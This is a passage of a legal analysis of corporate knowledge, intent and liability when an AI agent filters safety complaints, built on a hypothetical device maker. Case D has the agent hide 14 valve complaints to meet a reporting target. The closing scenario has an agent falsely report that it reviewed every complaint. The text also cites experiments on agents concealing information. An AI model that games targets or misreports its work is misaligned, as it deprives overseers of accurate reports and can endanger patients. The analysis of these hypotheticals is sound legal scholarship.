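The word "conscious" could help companies. WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Holds That False Claims Act Requires Subjective Inquiry* (2023) suggests that the decision may be better for defendants than early reports implied, because even the lowest of the three mental states seems to require awareness of the risk. In some civil cases, a defendant can be reckless for missing a risk so obvious that anyone should have seen it. The Court did not decide whether that is enough under this Act.

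### Why knowing that AI makes mistakes is not enough

The standard warning that an AI system can make mistakes, which almost everyone who uses one has seen, proves little about what a company knew. The Court's illustration in *SuperValu* helps explain why. A driver who sees a sign reading "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds" may not know what speed is too fast. But if a police officer told the driver that morning that anything over 50 mph was unreasonable, the driver can hardly claim to have been confused after being caught at 80. A standard AI warning is like the sign, while an audit showing that a particular agent drops one in five serious complaints is more like the officer's advice.

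In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette (2025) imagine a struggling hospital that tells an AI agent to maximize its receipts without breaking the law. After several months, the agent starts inflating the bills it sends to the government. They conclude that staff who missed this would be negligent at worst, which is too little for a fraud conviction. They are probably right on those facts. But if the billing manager noticed that receipts had jumped by a third with no increase in patients, and chose not to ask why, the government could plausibly bring a civil claim for reckless disregard, because the manager was aware of a specific warning sign.

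Even a bad audit result does not make a fault highly probable. Suppose the pump company's agent misses an entire pattern of complaints one time in five, and never reports a pattern that isn't there. The table starts with hypothetical probabilities of a fault and shows how likely a fault is after the executive has read "no new trend". The last column assumes that the agent leaves out all unconfirmed complaints and that nobody has confirmed any.

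| What the executive had heard | Chance of a fault before reading the summary | After, if the agent misses one pattern in five | After, if it omits every unconfirmed complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 2% | 0.4% | 2% |
| One hospital's report of a stuck valve | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| An engineer's warning | 60% | 23% | 60% |

The summary could not have mentioned the complaints, so it would have read the same whether or not the valves were faulty. An executive who suspected a fault and understood the effect of the instruction therefore had no reason to be reassured by "no new trend", though a summary that was merely unreliable would have offered some reassurance.

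A court has to determine what the executive really believed, so it would not decide a case by this arithmetic. The Model Penal Code, which the Court quoted in *Global-Tech*, makes an exception for people who actually believe that the fact does not exist. An executive who misunderstood the filter and sincerely trusted the summary would not be willfully blind. Still, the calculation suggests that proof of the agent's unreliability is much more useful to a claimant when combined with proof that the executive had some reason to worry about the valves.

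### What directors must arrange to hear

Shareholders can also accuse a company's directors of failing to find out. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where these are called *Caremark* claims after a 1996 case. Shareholders bring them on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. The shareholders must show that the directors made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Both require bad faith, partly because most companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, as Delaware law allows.

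The leading modern case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand II v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 a listeria outbreak in its products killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no committee on food safety, no regular process for discussing it and no rule about which safety reports it should see. It also alleged that managers received warnings during a crucial period, but the board heard nothing important about them. The court let the case proceed because food safety was central to the company's survival.

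Blue Bell's directors argued that government inspectors already watched its factories. As Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains, the court answered that following regulations did not show that the board had any monitoring system of its own. The pump company's directors could not defend themselves by pointing to device regulators either.

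The case became the first *Caremark* claim to reach trial. When the hearing ended in March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) still described a result in the directors' favor as highly probable, although their testimony about the reporting system had surprised the court.

A 2025 decision about the drug maker Teligent comes closest to the problem of an AI filter. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*, the court held that a board falls below the minimum standard if it leaves others to decide whether and when to report on compliance. A board that lets an AI agent choose which safety complaints it sees, with no rule about what the agent must pass on, has arguably done the same. The board would be in a much better position if it had required every complaint involving a hospital stay to reach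 a named director. If the agent then failed to pass one on, that would show that the system worked badly, which is usually not enough to prove bad faith.

The Teligent court dismissed the separate claim that directors had ignored warnings, because they seemed not to have understood them. A worse reporting system therefore makes it harder to show that anyone ignored the warnings it delivered. Officers have less protection. The court allowed claims against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer, who had allegedly kept known regulatory problems from the board, but not against the finance chief, whose job did not include drug compliance.

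None of these decisions concerned an AI summary. Delaware corporate law protects directors who rely in good faith on company records, or on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. A director who relied on an AI summary circulated as a company record might be protected, and would have a stronger claim to protection if an officer had reviewed and presented it. The protection would not cover a director who knew the summary was unreliable.

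Bad faith remains hard to prove. In August 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed claims against Boeing's directors over the door plug that blew out of a 737 in January 2024. Shareholders had alleged "dozens" of red flags, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026). But the board had discussed safety at every meeting, and even gross negligence is not bad faith, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* notes. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) adds that a red flag must clearly signal illegality or impending damage and relate closely to the harm that followed.

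A report that the pump company's agent omits one in five serious complaints might not meet that standard by itself, because it concerns the software, not the valves. Shareholders could argue that a device maker that loses serious complaints will almost inevitably break the rules on reporting injuries. That argument would be stronger if the audit had found omitted complaints that the company was legally required to report.

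Directors who receive such an audit also need to do more than appear to respond. In January 2026, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick let claims proceed against directors of the real estate company eXp over their handling of sexual misconduct allegations (Hanley, *Chancery Court*). She held that a response to red flags is not enough if it was plausibly "nominal" or deliberately slow (quoted in Mondaq, *Court of Chancery Opens the Door for Expanded Caremark Liability*). A 2025 claim against directors of Regions Financial also survived because they delayed (Weinstein, Richter and colleagues, *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*). The shareholder wanted them to repay $191 million that the company had paid out. A board that asked for a "review" of the summarizer but never followed up would be taking a similar risk.

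### Case C with different facts

Case C would be worst for the company if the executive had just heard about stuck valves when giving the instruction, and nobody was responsible for confirming complaints. Unconfirmed complaints would then never be reported, and a jury could easily find that the executive strongly suspected a problem and took a deliberate step to avoid confirming it. This is also close to the interference with information that Sarch thinks should be punished.

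Now suppose the January instruction had an innocent reason. Duplicate reports had made the summary unreadable, and a team of nurses had five days to confirm each complaint and send it on. The executive had heard nothing about valves. The willful blindness claim would fail on both conditions, even if the nurses had fallen behind and let the 14 complaints pile up. But if the engineer warned the executive in March and the instruction stayed in force, a claimant could argue that the executive was now keeping it for a different reason. That would be hard to prove without some further act by the executive, such as refusing the nurses' request to report the backlog.

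In another version, an audit had shown that the agent dropped one in five serious complaints. The company's liability would depend on who read the audit and what they did next. An executive who never saw it would not have been conscious of its findings. One who read it and then signed the invoices for the veterans' hospitals without further checks could well be reckless under the False Claims Act. The executive might reply that the vendor had promised a fix, and under *SuperValu* an honest belief in that promise would matter. A request for a retest would help show that the belief was honest, while an email asking the auditors to stop putting their results in writing would be evidence against it.

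Finally, the vendor's default settings might have filtered out the complaints. If nobody at the company knew that the product hid unconfirmed complaints, nobody took a deliberate step to avoid them, though the company may have been negligent in not reading the manual. The result could change if an administrator had seen the setting, understood it and left it on after hearing about the valves. A notice from the vendor would resemble the one sent to the pharmacy chains in 2006, if a person read it.

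| Version of case C | Fact that would hurt the company most | Records that could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | The executive had already heard about the valves | Dated history of the instructions, and the executive's messages and meetings beforehand |
| Innocent business reason | The executive kept the filter after learning that it hid valve complaints | The nurses' backlog reports and the executive's replies |
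| Ignored audit | The executive read the result and cancelled the retest | The audit, its distribution list, records of who opened it, and budget decisions |
| Vendor's default | An administrator reviewed the setting and chose to keep it | The original settings, the log of changes, the vendor's notices and support requests |

Many of these records are not in the summary or the agent's own log. A claimant who asks only for "AI outputs" could miss the email that explains them. Prosecutors applying the Justice Department's December memorandum would have reason to ask for both the outputs and the email.

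### Whether this punishes companies for using better tools

A company might object that its agent was better than the people it replaced. Suppose clerks used to miss 30 of every 100 serious complaints and the agent misses 20. Punishing the company for an improvement would be perverse.

Adopting the agent is not enough to meet any of these tests. Willful blindness requires a suspicion and an attempt to avoid confirming it, and a company that wanted to stay ignorant would be unlikely to choose a more accurate tool. Recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk, so the company could use the clerks' record to defend its decision. Boeing's lawyers, writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, read the 2026 decision as protecting directors who reasonably believe they are fulfilling their oversight duties. Choosing the better system after a fair comparison would be good evidence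 of that belief.

But the agent can also be compared with the same agent plus a human check. If a quick check would catch half of the agent's omissions, the company could have missed 10 complaints instead of 20. An executive who knows this and refuses the check has to justify the extra 10, and can't do so by pointing to the clerks' 30. The company could also have checked only the complaints that involved a hospital stay, which would have meant reading three documents that quarter. The agent's better average is also no defence if the executive deliberately switched off the part of the system that would have reported the valves.

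The objection is stronger for testing. Few companies measured how many complaints their clerks missed, but an AI system is easy to audit, and the audit leaves a document that a claimant can use. A company that tests its agent and does little about the result may therefore be in more legal danger than one that never tested. *Global-Tech* only partly solves this problem, because a company that skips testing out of indifference, without suspecting anything, is not willfully blind. A claimant would have to rely instead on negligence, or on a regulation that required the test.

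## Proposals to define company knowledge by its information systems

Some legal scholars propose deciding what a company knew or intended by examining how its systems store, search and act on information, instead of looking for a person who knew. No court has adopted any of these theories in full, but two judges on Australia's highest court have endorsed reasoning very close to one of them.

### Having information without knowing

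*Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) argues that the law confuses information with knowledge. In its example, someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information needed to tell whether that makes five dollars, but probably doesn't know until they add the amounts and get $4.94. Respondeat superior lets a company spread information so thinly that no employee knows enough. The collective knowledge doctrine risks treating all the information in a company as knowledge.

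Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, proposes a sliding test with two factors. "Effort" is what it would cost the company to manage the information, and "obviousness" is how well similar companies would have handled it. Roughly, a company would count as knowing a fact if it could have worked it out cheaply and its competitors would have noticed it. The test is meant to make companies look for problems without wasting money on the search. Such waste is possible, since by the count Diamantis cites, JPMorgan had about three times as many compliance officers as the FBI had agents.

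Both factors count against the pump company. One person could read 61 complaints in a day, and most device makers would probably notice that 14 of them described the same valve fault. The result would be less clear if someone could find the fault only by comparing one complaint with one supplier's test report among a million files.

### Treating software as part of the company's mind

Diamantis argues in *The Problem of Algorithmic Corporate Misconduct* that companies will automate too early if they can be liable for harm caused by an employee but not for the same harm caused by an algorithm. Blaming the programmer would often fail, because a system that teaches itself can cause harm even when everyone who built it was careful.

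The proposed solution borrows the idea of extended cognition from philosophy. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto decides to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes there. Clark and Chalmers argued that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as someone with a good memory believes it before recalling it. They considered the notebook part of Otto's mind because he uses it constantly, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. They were less sure whether he must also have accepted the information when he wrote it down.

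Diamantis's *The Extended Corporate Mind* applies the idea to algorithms that help a company remember or decide. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Corporate Crime Escape Hatch*, he concludes that the law must "sometimes" treat companies as if they know what is on their servers.

The philosophers' conditions give an awkward result for the pump company. Its staff used the weekly summary constantly, could open it easily and trusted its statement that there was "no new trend", so the company's extended mind would contain that false belief. The 14 complaints would not be part of that mind, because nobody consulted them or had ever accepted what they reported.

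Diamantis's rule for courts avoids this difficulty. If a company uses an algorithm to do an employee's job, a court would give the company the same mental state as one whose employees behaved the same way. The court would not have to decide whether software can think. It would imagine a clerk who processed 61 complaints and wrote "no new trend". That clerk would have known about each valve complaint but, if the mistake was honest, would have missed the pattern.

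Comparing software to a clerk is harder when the software does something no clerk could, such as processing a million documents overnight and keeping no memory of them. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) offers a clearer test for which algorithms a company should answer for. Under this test, a company "employs" an algorithm if it substantially controls and benefits from it, and is then liable as it would be for a human employee. If the offence requires knowledge, a court would still have to decide what counts as the algorithm's equivalent of knowledge.

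### Perrier's formula

Perrier also starts from extended cognition but tries to measure what a company knows. Take a fact that matters legally, such as "several recent complaints describe the same valve fault". The company could establish it in various ways, from reading the files to running an AI search. Perrier gives each procedure a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − *e*) ÷ (1 + *T*/*τ*)

*T* is the procedure's average cost, usually in time. *τ* is a reference time that depends on the context, and a procedure that takes exactly that long loses half its score. *e* is the chance that the procedure gets the fact wrong. It combines the chances of failing to find the right documents (*r*), misstating what they contain (*g*) and checking the result wrongly (*v*). If these errors are independent,

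*e* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *g*)(1 − *v*)

The company's score for the fact is the score of its best procedure. The company counts as knowing the fact if this score reaches a threshold, which may vary with the stakes and the legal standard. Perrier also proposes a company-wide index, the share of legally important facts, weighted by importance, on which the company reaches the threshold.

The figures below for the pump company are hypothetical. A working day is eight hours and a working week is 40.

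| Procedure | Time | *r*, *g* and *v* | Total error | Score if *τ* is a day | Score if *τ* is a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the weekly summary | 1 minute | 2%, 50%, 10% | 56% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Read all 61 complaints | 6 hours | 2%, 0%, 5% | 7% | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Run an AI search by part and have an engineer check it | 15 minutes | 5%, 4%, 3% | 12% | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Perrier uses a threshold of 0.7 in a simulation. At that threshold, a company with the AI search tool counts as knowing about the fault. Without the tool, the answer depends on whether the court chooses a day or a week as the reference time, and the formula provides no way to choose between them.

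Perrier uses the score to distinguish several mental states. A company has actual knowledge if it ran a sufficiently reliable procedure, and constructive knowledge if it could have run one but didn't. The pump company ran only the summary, so its knowledge would be constructive. A company is willfully blind if it deliberately avoids an easy, accurate check. In one example, a data scientist notices a possible side effect in a drug trial, and her manager tells her not to go "chasing statistical ghosts". A company is reckless if it relies on a procedure despite clear evidence that it is unreliable.

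In the simulation, two imaginary firms searched 62 documents, some of which used euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing. LegacyCorp searched for keywords, while ModernCorp searched by meaning and had GPT-4 check the results. ModernCorp scored 0.83 on all four legal questions. LegacyCorp scored zero on two of them because its search missed documents. It found everything on the other two but scored 0.62 and 0.63, below the threshold, because it took about six seconds, compared with ModernCorp's two. These scores imply a reference time of about ten seconds. A judge would be unlikely to care about a four-second difference, and Perrier simulated the search times instead of measuring them.

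Multiplying speed by reliability also has the odd result that a perfect investigation taking exactly the reference time scores 0.5, the same as an instant coin toss on a yes-or-no question.

The score also leaves out what the procedure found. Perrier describes a medical device maker whose reliable monitoring system finds a failure rate of 0.1 percent, twice the limit. Perrier concludes that the claim "the device is safe" now has a low score. But the score depends only on cost and error, so a reliable system would score equally well if it had found the device safe. A court would have to consider the result separately.

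A court could measure some of the inputs by having an expert time the search and test it on complaints that people had already classified. Perrier would have companies record the results in a "validation certificate", with a cautious upper limit on the true rate of each kind of error. One way to calculate the limit, at 95 percent confidence, is to add √(ln 20 ÷ 2*n*) to the error rate observed in *n* tests. If a search gets 5 percent of 61 test complaints wrong, the limit is 21 percent. With the same observed error rate in 2,000 test complaints, it falls to 8 percent. Perrier overlooks that 95 percent confidence in each of three limits guarantees only 85 percent confidence in all of them together.

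Even a good certificate covers only complaints like those in the test, so it might be useless for a new kind of valve. No expert can measure the right threshold or reference time, or how much each fact matters. A court using the formula would at least have to state those choices openly.

### Reading intention from a company's routines

Elise Bant, of the University of Western Australia, looks at what a company does instead of what it could find out. In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) argues that companies form and reveal their intentions through the systems they adopt, including policies, habits and software. She calls this theory "systems intentionality" and compares a system to a recipe. Someone who follows a cake recipe intends to bake a cake, even if a food processor does the mixing or a helper follows the steps in the mistaken hope of ruining the cake. If a cook claims to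 be making a cake but produces pancakes, Bant would presume that the cook meant to make pancakes and leave the cook to prove a mistake, which becomes harder the more often it happens.

On this view, a company knows the features its systems need in order to work, because otherwise the systems would work only by luck. A company can run a system on purpose without intending every result, so a court would have to judge intent from the system's design, including its default settings and missing checks, and from what the company did when something went wrong. The majority in *Quoine v B2C2* asked what a programmer had known, but Bant thinks it often makes little sense to search for a responsible person behind automated harm. Bant has also applied the theory to Robodebt, an automated Australian government scheme that wrongly demanded repayment of welfare benefits.

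The theory has had some success in court. The High Court of Australia's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024) concerned a college whose courses the government funded through student loans. There was a known risk that people would enroll without realizing it, or without being suited to a course. The college removed safeguards against this so that more of them could still be enrolled when it became entitled to their fees. According to Ashurst's *High Court finds removing customer safeguards can lead to unconscionable conduct*, the court found that the college had broken a consumer law against unconscionable conduct, even without evidence that the decision makers wanted students to suffer.

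Two of the seven judges discussed corporate intention at length. Justice Gordon wrote that companies "'think' and act through systems" and cited Bant's work. Justice Edelman accepted that a company's knowledge may be "implicit in a system" (quoted in Cheong's *Corporate Systems Liability and English Attribution Doctrine*), but he referred to systems built "with the authority of senior persons controlling the company". Bant objects that this qualification could send courts back to looking for a responsible individual, and would let executives plead ignorance of bad practices that the company had tolerated for years. Cheong writes that two more judges, Steward and Beech-Jones, supported Gordon's reasoning, while Bant says only that they arguably did.

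The decision offers limited support for finding knowledge where no person had any, because people at the college had chosen to remove the safeguards. Hearsay's *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* reports that the court also dismissed an appeal by the college's former acting chief executive, Mr Wills, so he remained personally liable for being knowingly involved. Cheong sees English courts moving in the same direction in cases about parent companies, such as *Vedanta*. Those cases concerned a duty of care, so they are weak evidence of how an English court would decide what a company knew or intended.

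### Using the AI system's goals as evidence of intent

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts examine an AI system as evidence about the people who built and used it. Courts would treat the system's goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care. They would then graph how each person, company and AI system influenced the outcome, and use the graph to divide blame among developers, deployers and users.

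They call this a "permeable" legal fiction because the court looks through the machine to the people behind it. They reject legal personhood for AI, which critics fear would shield those people. They also worry that the law may blame whoever was closest to the machine. After a fatal crash involving an Uber self-driving test car in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver.

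A system's goals may appear in its instructions, in the data used to adapt it, or in its reward function, the formula that scores its behavior during training. Mukherjee and Chang would treat a reward function designed to get around copyright protection as direct evidence of intent to infringe. A broad goal such as "maximize user engagement at all costs" might show only recklessness or negligence.

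The wording of the target given to the pump company's agent in case D would matter a great deal. An agent could honestly meet a broad goal such as "Close 95 percent of complaints within a week," but "Report no new trends this quarter" amounts almost to an instruction to make the omission. The developer's reward function would probably be less revealing, since a general-purpose model's training is unlikely to have involved this company's complaints.

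Mukherjee and Chang's proxy for foresight is less convincing. A warning in the agent's log that serious complaints were going unreported would be good evidence of what a careful company could have foreseen. But they would also treat developers as knowing the risks described in a model's training data. A model trained on much of the public internet has processed warnings about almost everything, so its developer could hardly argue that any harm was unforeseeable.

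### Stored data, ignorance and negligence

Any theory that equates access with knowledge could punish companies for keeping good records. Perrier's formula is the most exposed to this objection, because a better search tool can never lower a company's score. A company that bought one to study its sales might then count as knowing thousands of facts about its products that nobody had any reason to look for. Perrier could reply that the formula covers only legally relevant facts, but people often learn which facts were relevant only after an accident. The German rule on organizing knowledge handles this better because it depends on whether the company had a particular reason to look, and Perrier's formula would improve with the same condition. Bant's theory largely avoids the problem, because a company would know how its complaints system worked without knowing everything stored in it.

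Companies might also respond by keeping their search tools bad to get a low score like LegacyCorp's. Perrier answers with the example of a bank that saves money by keeping an outdated system for detecting money laundering while its competitors use better ones. Because the bank had the data and staff to build a better system, Perrier counts that system as available to it. This closes the loophole, but the formula then measures what the bank should have built. Diamantis's obviousness factor also compares a company with its competitors, which doesn't help if the whole industry is equally ignorant. Mukherjee and Chang cite a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, in which Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

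The tugboat case was about negligence, which makes it awkward support for a measure of knowledge. Diamantis criticizes prosecutors for bringing knowledge-based charges against companies that were merely negligent with information. Yet a court deciding whether a company was careful would also ask how much a check would have cost and what other companies did. One reply is that knowledge would require a far cheaper and more obvious discovery than negligence does. Another is that a company has no awareness apart from the way it handles information, so a court can determine what it knew only by examining its systems.

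The second reply does not establish the awareness that makes doing wrong knowingly worse than doing it carelessly, although it is a respectable philosophical position. Legislators could avoid this difficulty by creating a separate offence, with its own penalty, for companies that fail to use information they have.

Bant has a better answer on intention, since courts also infer people's intentions from repeated conduct. Making the company prove a mistake is harder to defend. It might be acceptable in a consumer case, but in a criminal trial the prosecution normally has to prove intent.

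### Cases A and D

The agent omitted the same 14 complaints in both cases, by mistake in case A and to meet a target in case D.

| Theory | Case A | Case D |
|---|---|---|
| Diamantis, functional knowledge | The company probably knew about the fault | Same as case A |
| Diamantis, extended mind | The company knew about the complaints, as a clerk would have, but did not mean to hide them | The company hid the complaints on purpose |
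| Perrier | The company had constructive knowledge if a good enough search was available | Same as case A |
| Bant | The omission was a mistake, if the company can prove it | The company intended to meet the target this way, unless it can prove a mistake |
| Mukherjee and Chang | The agent's design may show carelessness | The target may show that whoever set it was reckless or careless |

The functional test and Perrier's formula measure how easily the company could have found the fault, so the agent's reason for the omission makes no difference. The extended mind theory differs most from current law in case D. Judge Posner thought a company might be liable for fraud when a subordinate knowingly gives superiors false information, and investors suing over the company's public statement could compare the agent to that subordinate.

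A court would first need to know which case it was dealing with. If an expert reran the agent and the valve complaints disappeared in 90 of 100 runs with the target and in two of 100 without it, the target would almost certainly be the cause. A court might still doubt that anyone at the company had wanted this result. But if managers saw those figures and kept the target, the company could hardly call the next omission a mistake. The court would then not need a new theory of company knowledge, because the managers themselves would have known.

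## Proposals to hold deployers or developers responsible without proof of intent

In case D of the pump company example, where the AI agent hid 14 valve complaints to meet a target, a prosecutor may find that nobody had a guilty mind. Lawyers and legislators have suggested several ways to assign responsibility anyway, either to the deployer that used the agent or to the developer that built the model.

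### Whether criminal law has a gap

Peterson and Nolette argue that prosecutors will struggle to convict anyone when an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Besides the hospital whose agent inflates its bills, they imagine a small trading firm that tells its agent not to break securities law. The firm doesn't know that the agent learned from a copy of the federal code that predates Congress's explicit ban on spoofing in 2010. Spoofing means placing orders while planning to cancel them, which misleads other traders about demand. The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does a great deal of it. Spoofing carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, but nobody at the firm knowingly did anything wrong.

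For the same reason, the firm would be hard to convict. Peterson and Nolette doubt that treating the agent as an employee would help, since its reasons would be mostly impossible to examine. That is a little too pessimistic, because an expert who reran the agent with up-to-date code could probably show why it had spoofed, though this would not establish a guilty mind.

One answer is that the law has no gap to close, because crime requires fault. Some decisions that Peterson and Nolette cite support this view. In a 1999 case against the city of Jacksonville, a federal appeals court held that due process generally forbids criminal punishment without "some form of personal blameworthiness". An Iowa court would allow one person to be punished for another's offence only if the penalty was slight, the conviction carried no damaging stigma, and the defendant had been at least negligent.

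This argument is convincing for the firm's traders, who do not deserve to go to prison over an outdated file. It is weaker for the firm, because a firm can only be fined and American courts already convict companies of crimes that their managers tried to prevent. But in those cases an employee chose to commit the crime, and in case D nobody did. The Justice Department's December memorandum also warns prosecutors against treating poor controls as intent.

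A company might respond by setting its agents aggressive targets and keeping the profits from crimes that nobody ordered. This would not be safe for long, because a manager would eventually notice the pattern.

Peterson and Nolette expect the government to turn first to civil claims, some of which allow double or triple damages. Legislatures could also lower the mental state required for some crimes to negligence, or remove the requirement. The responsible corporate officer doctrine is an existing model. Under it, an officer can be guilty of a misdemeanor under the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act without knowing of the violation.

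That Act covers medical devices. If the pump company shipped pumps without proper complaint-handling procedures, a jury could in theory convict an officer who had the power to correct the problem, even if no person had read any of the complaints. For a device maker, the gap therefore concerns fraud much more than safety.

### Objective standards for agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose using objective standards, like the one in negligence, instead of looking for a mental state.

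They would apply this approach to AI in two ways. A court would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Where a person would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, those who design, maintain or use an AI program would be liable for acting unreasonably. Where the law already sets a stricter standard, that standard would still apply. A firm that manages clients' money as a fiduciary, for example, would owe them the highest standard of care whether a person or a program did the work.

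These proposals rest on the idea that the law examines people's states of mind mainly to protect their freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a man accused of making online threats had some understanding of their threatening nature, because people might otherwise censor their own lawful speech for fear of being wrongly convicted. That reasoning does not apply to software, which has no fear of conviction and no liberty to protect.

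A newspaper that faced greater liability for an AI-written error than for a reporter's might stop using AI for valuable work. Ayres and Balkin partly avoid this problem by keeping ordinary defamation rules for people who publish a chatbot's output, though they would expect those people to take reasonable steps to check it.

Ayres and Balkin's proposal would help the pump company's investors, who could win by showing that the company had set up its agent carelessly. But it would treat an AI agent's mistakes more harshly than a person's. The investors would lose their fraud claim for lack of scienter if a clerk had honestly overlooked the valve complaints, but they might win if an AI agent had overlooked them. Ayres and Balkin want to stop companies from reducing their duty of care by using AI, which is a good principle, but here their proposal would increase that duty.

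The presumption of intent would also apply equally to cases A and D, because a careful company could foresee that an agent might miss complaints by mistake or hide them to meet a target. Negligence is a sensible basis for making a company compensate people, but it is a poor substitute for intent in a fraud claim.

### Treating the agent as an employee

If courts extended respondeat superior, the best-known form of vicarious liability, to AI, the claimant would have to prove that the agent did something wrongful as part of its work. The deployer could reply that the act was unrelated to that work. Employers sometimes succeed with this defence. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a California decision that a hospital was not liable for an employee's sexual assault. Deployers would find this defence harder to use because an agent seldom does anything except its work,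 though it might succeed if a hacker had taken control of the agent.

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. When he claimed it, the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) recounts how a Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt $812.02, including fees. The tribunal did not have to decide what anyone at the airline intended, because Moffatt had complained of a careless false statement.

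Fraud is more difficult because an employer is liable for an employee's fraud when the employee meant to deceive, and a court would need an equivalent of that intent for software. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The court would then attribute that conduct to a person or firm, without making the AI a legal person. They rely on experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies.

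Case D suits their approach well because the agent's omission served a target. Diamantis's extended corporate mind theory leads to a similar result. But if the agent's strategy came from the situation people had put it in, as Shkolnikov's experiments suggest it might, calling the omission intentional would reveal little about the company's fault.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has adopted a much more modest rule. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant cannot argue in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell introduced the bill (*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

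AB 316 is simple, but its effect is doubtful. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no case in which the defence it bars had succeeded, and stressed that claimants must still prove every part of their case. In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an Assembly committee had already described a deeper problem, which the bill leaves to the courts: they may struggle to decide what was foreseeable, and who was to blame, when a system behaves unpredictably.

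The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an AI system. The final text addresses this concern by allowing defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability, or the fault of others.

The pump company could probably still defend itself against a fraud claim by showing that its agent acted alone, even though intent is missing from that list. A claimant might argue that the omission rules out this defense, but the claimant has to prove that the company meant to deceive someone, and the committee expected defendants to be able to dispute what a claimant has to prove.

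AB 316 would be more useful to a patient who sued the company for negligence over case D. The company could not blame the agent, but it could still argue, despite the published experiments on concealment, that nobody could have foreseen an agent hiding complaints to meet a target. The law does not define "harm", so it appears to cover financial losses as well as injuries.

### Failing to prevent fraud

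The United Kingdom makes some organizations criminally liable for frauds they did not order. Under section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, a large organization is guilty of an offence if a person associated with it commits fraud to benefit it or, in some cases, its clients. An organization is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. Associated people include employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services for the organization. The offence came into force on September 1, 2025, according to Pump Court's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2025).

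Prosecutors don't need to show that directors or senior managers ordered or knew about the fraud, as the UK government's *Failure to Prevent Fraud Guidance* explains. The organization can avoid conviction by proving that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. The only penalty is a fine.

This rule very probably does not apply if no human committed a fraud, although it looks ideal for AI. The Act refers to a *person* who commits an offence, and software is not a person. The underlying offence also requires a guilty mind. For fraud by false representation, someone must act dishonestly, know that a statement is or might be untrue or misleading, and intend a gain or loss. WilmerHale's *How AI use can increase failure to prevent fraud risk* (2026) confirms that prosecutors must prove the individual's fraud beyond reasonable doubt, even if they never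 charge that individual. In case D they could not prove such a fraud, however bad the company's procedures were.

The gap is smaller than it first appears because of the words "might be". WilmerHale imagines a finance director who approves an AI-written announcement that a project has become a profitable contract. The director knows the contract is unsigned, hopes the news will raise the share price, and expects to blame the AI if anyone complains. Prosecutors could use the director's training in AI's limitations as evidence of dishonesty. They would also look for prompts such as "highlight commercial progress", which encourage exaggeration without requesting a false statement.

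The pump company's executive had much less reason for doubt. But an executive who knew that this agent cut complaints to meet its targets, and signed anyway to protect sales, could well be guilty. The company would then have to prove that its procedures were reasonable.

Parliament could close the remaining gap with a separate offence of failing to prevent serious harm by an AI system, again with a defence of reasonable procedures. This would punish the company for its poor controls without accusing it of a fraud that nobody committed. The offence would need a clear list of harms, because otherwise a company might be prosecuted for any expensive software error.

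### When the model misleads the company that uses it

Suppose the agent opened only 40 of the 61 complaints but reported that it had reviewed them all. The pump company is then a victim as well as a potential defendant, and it may want to sue the developer.

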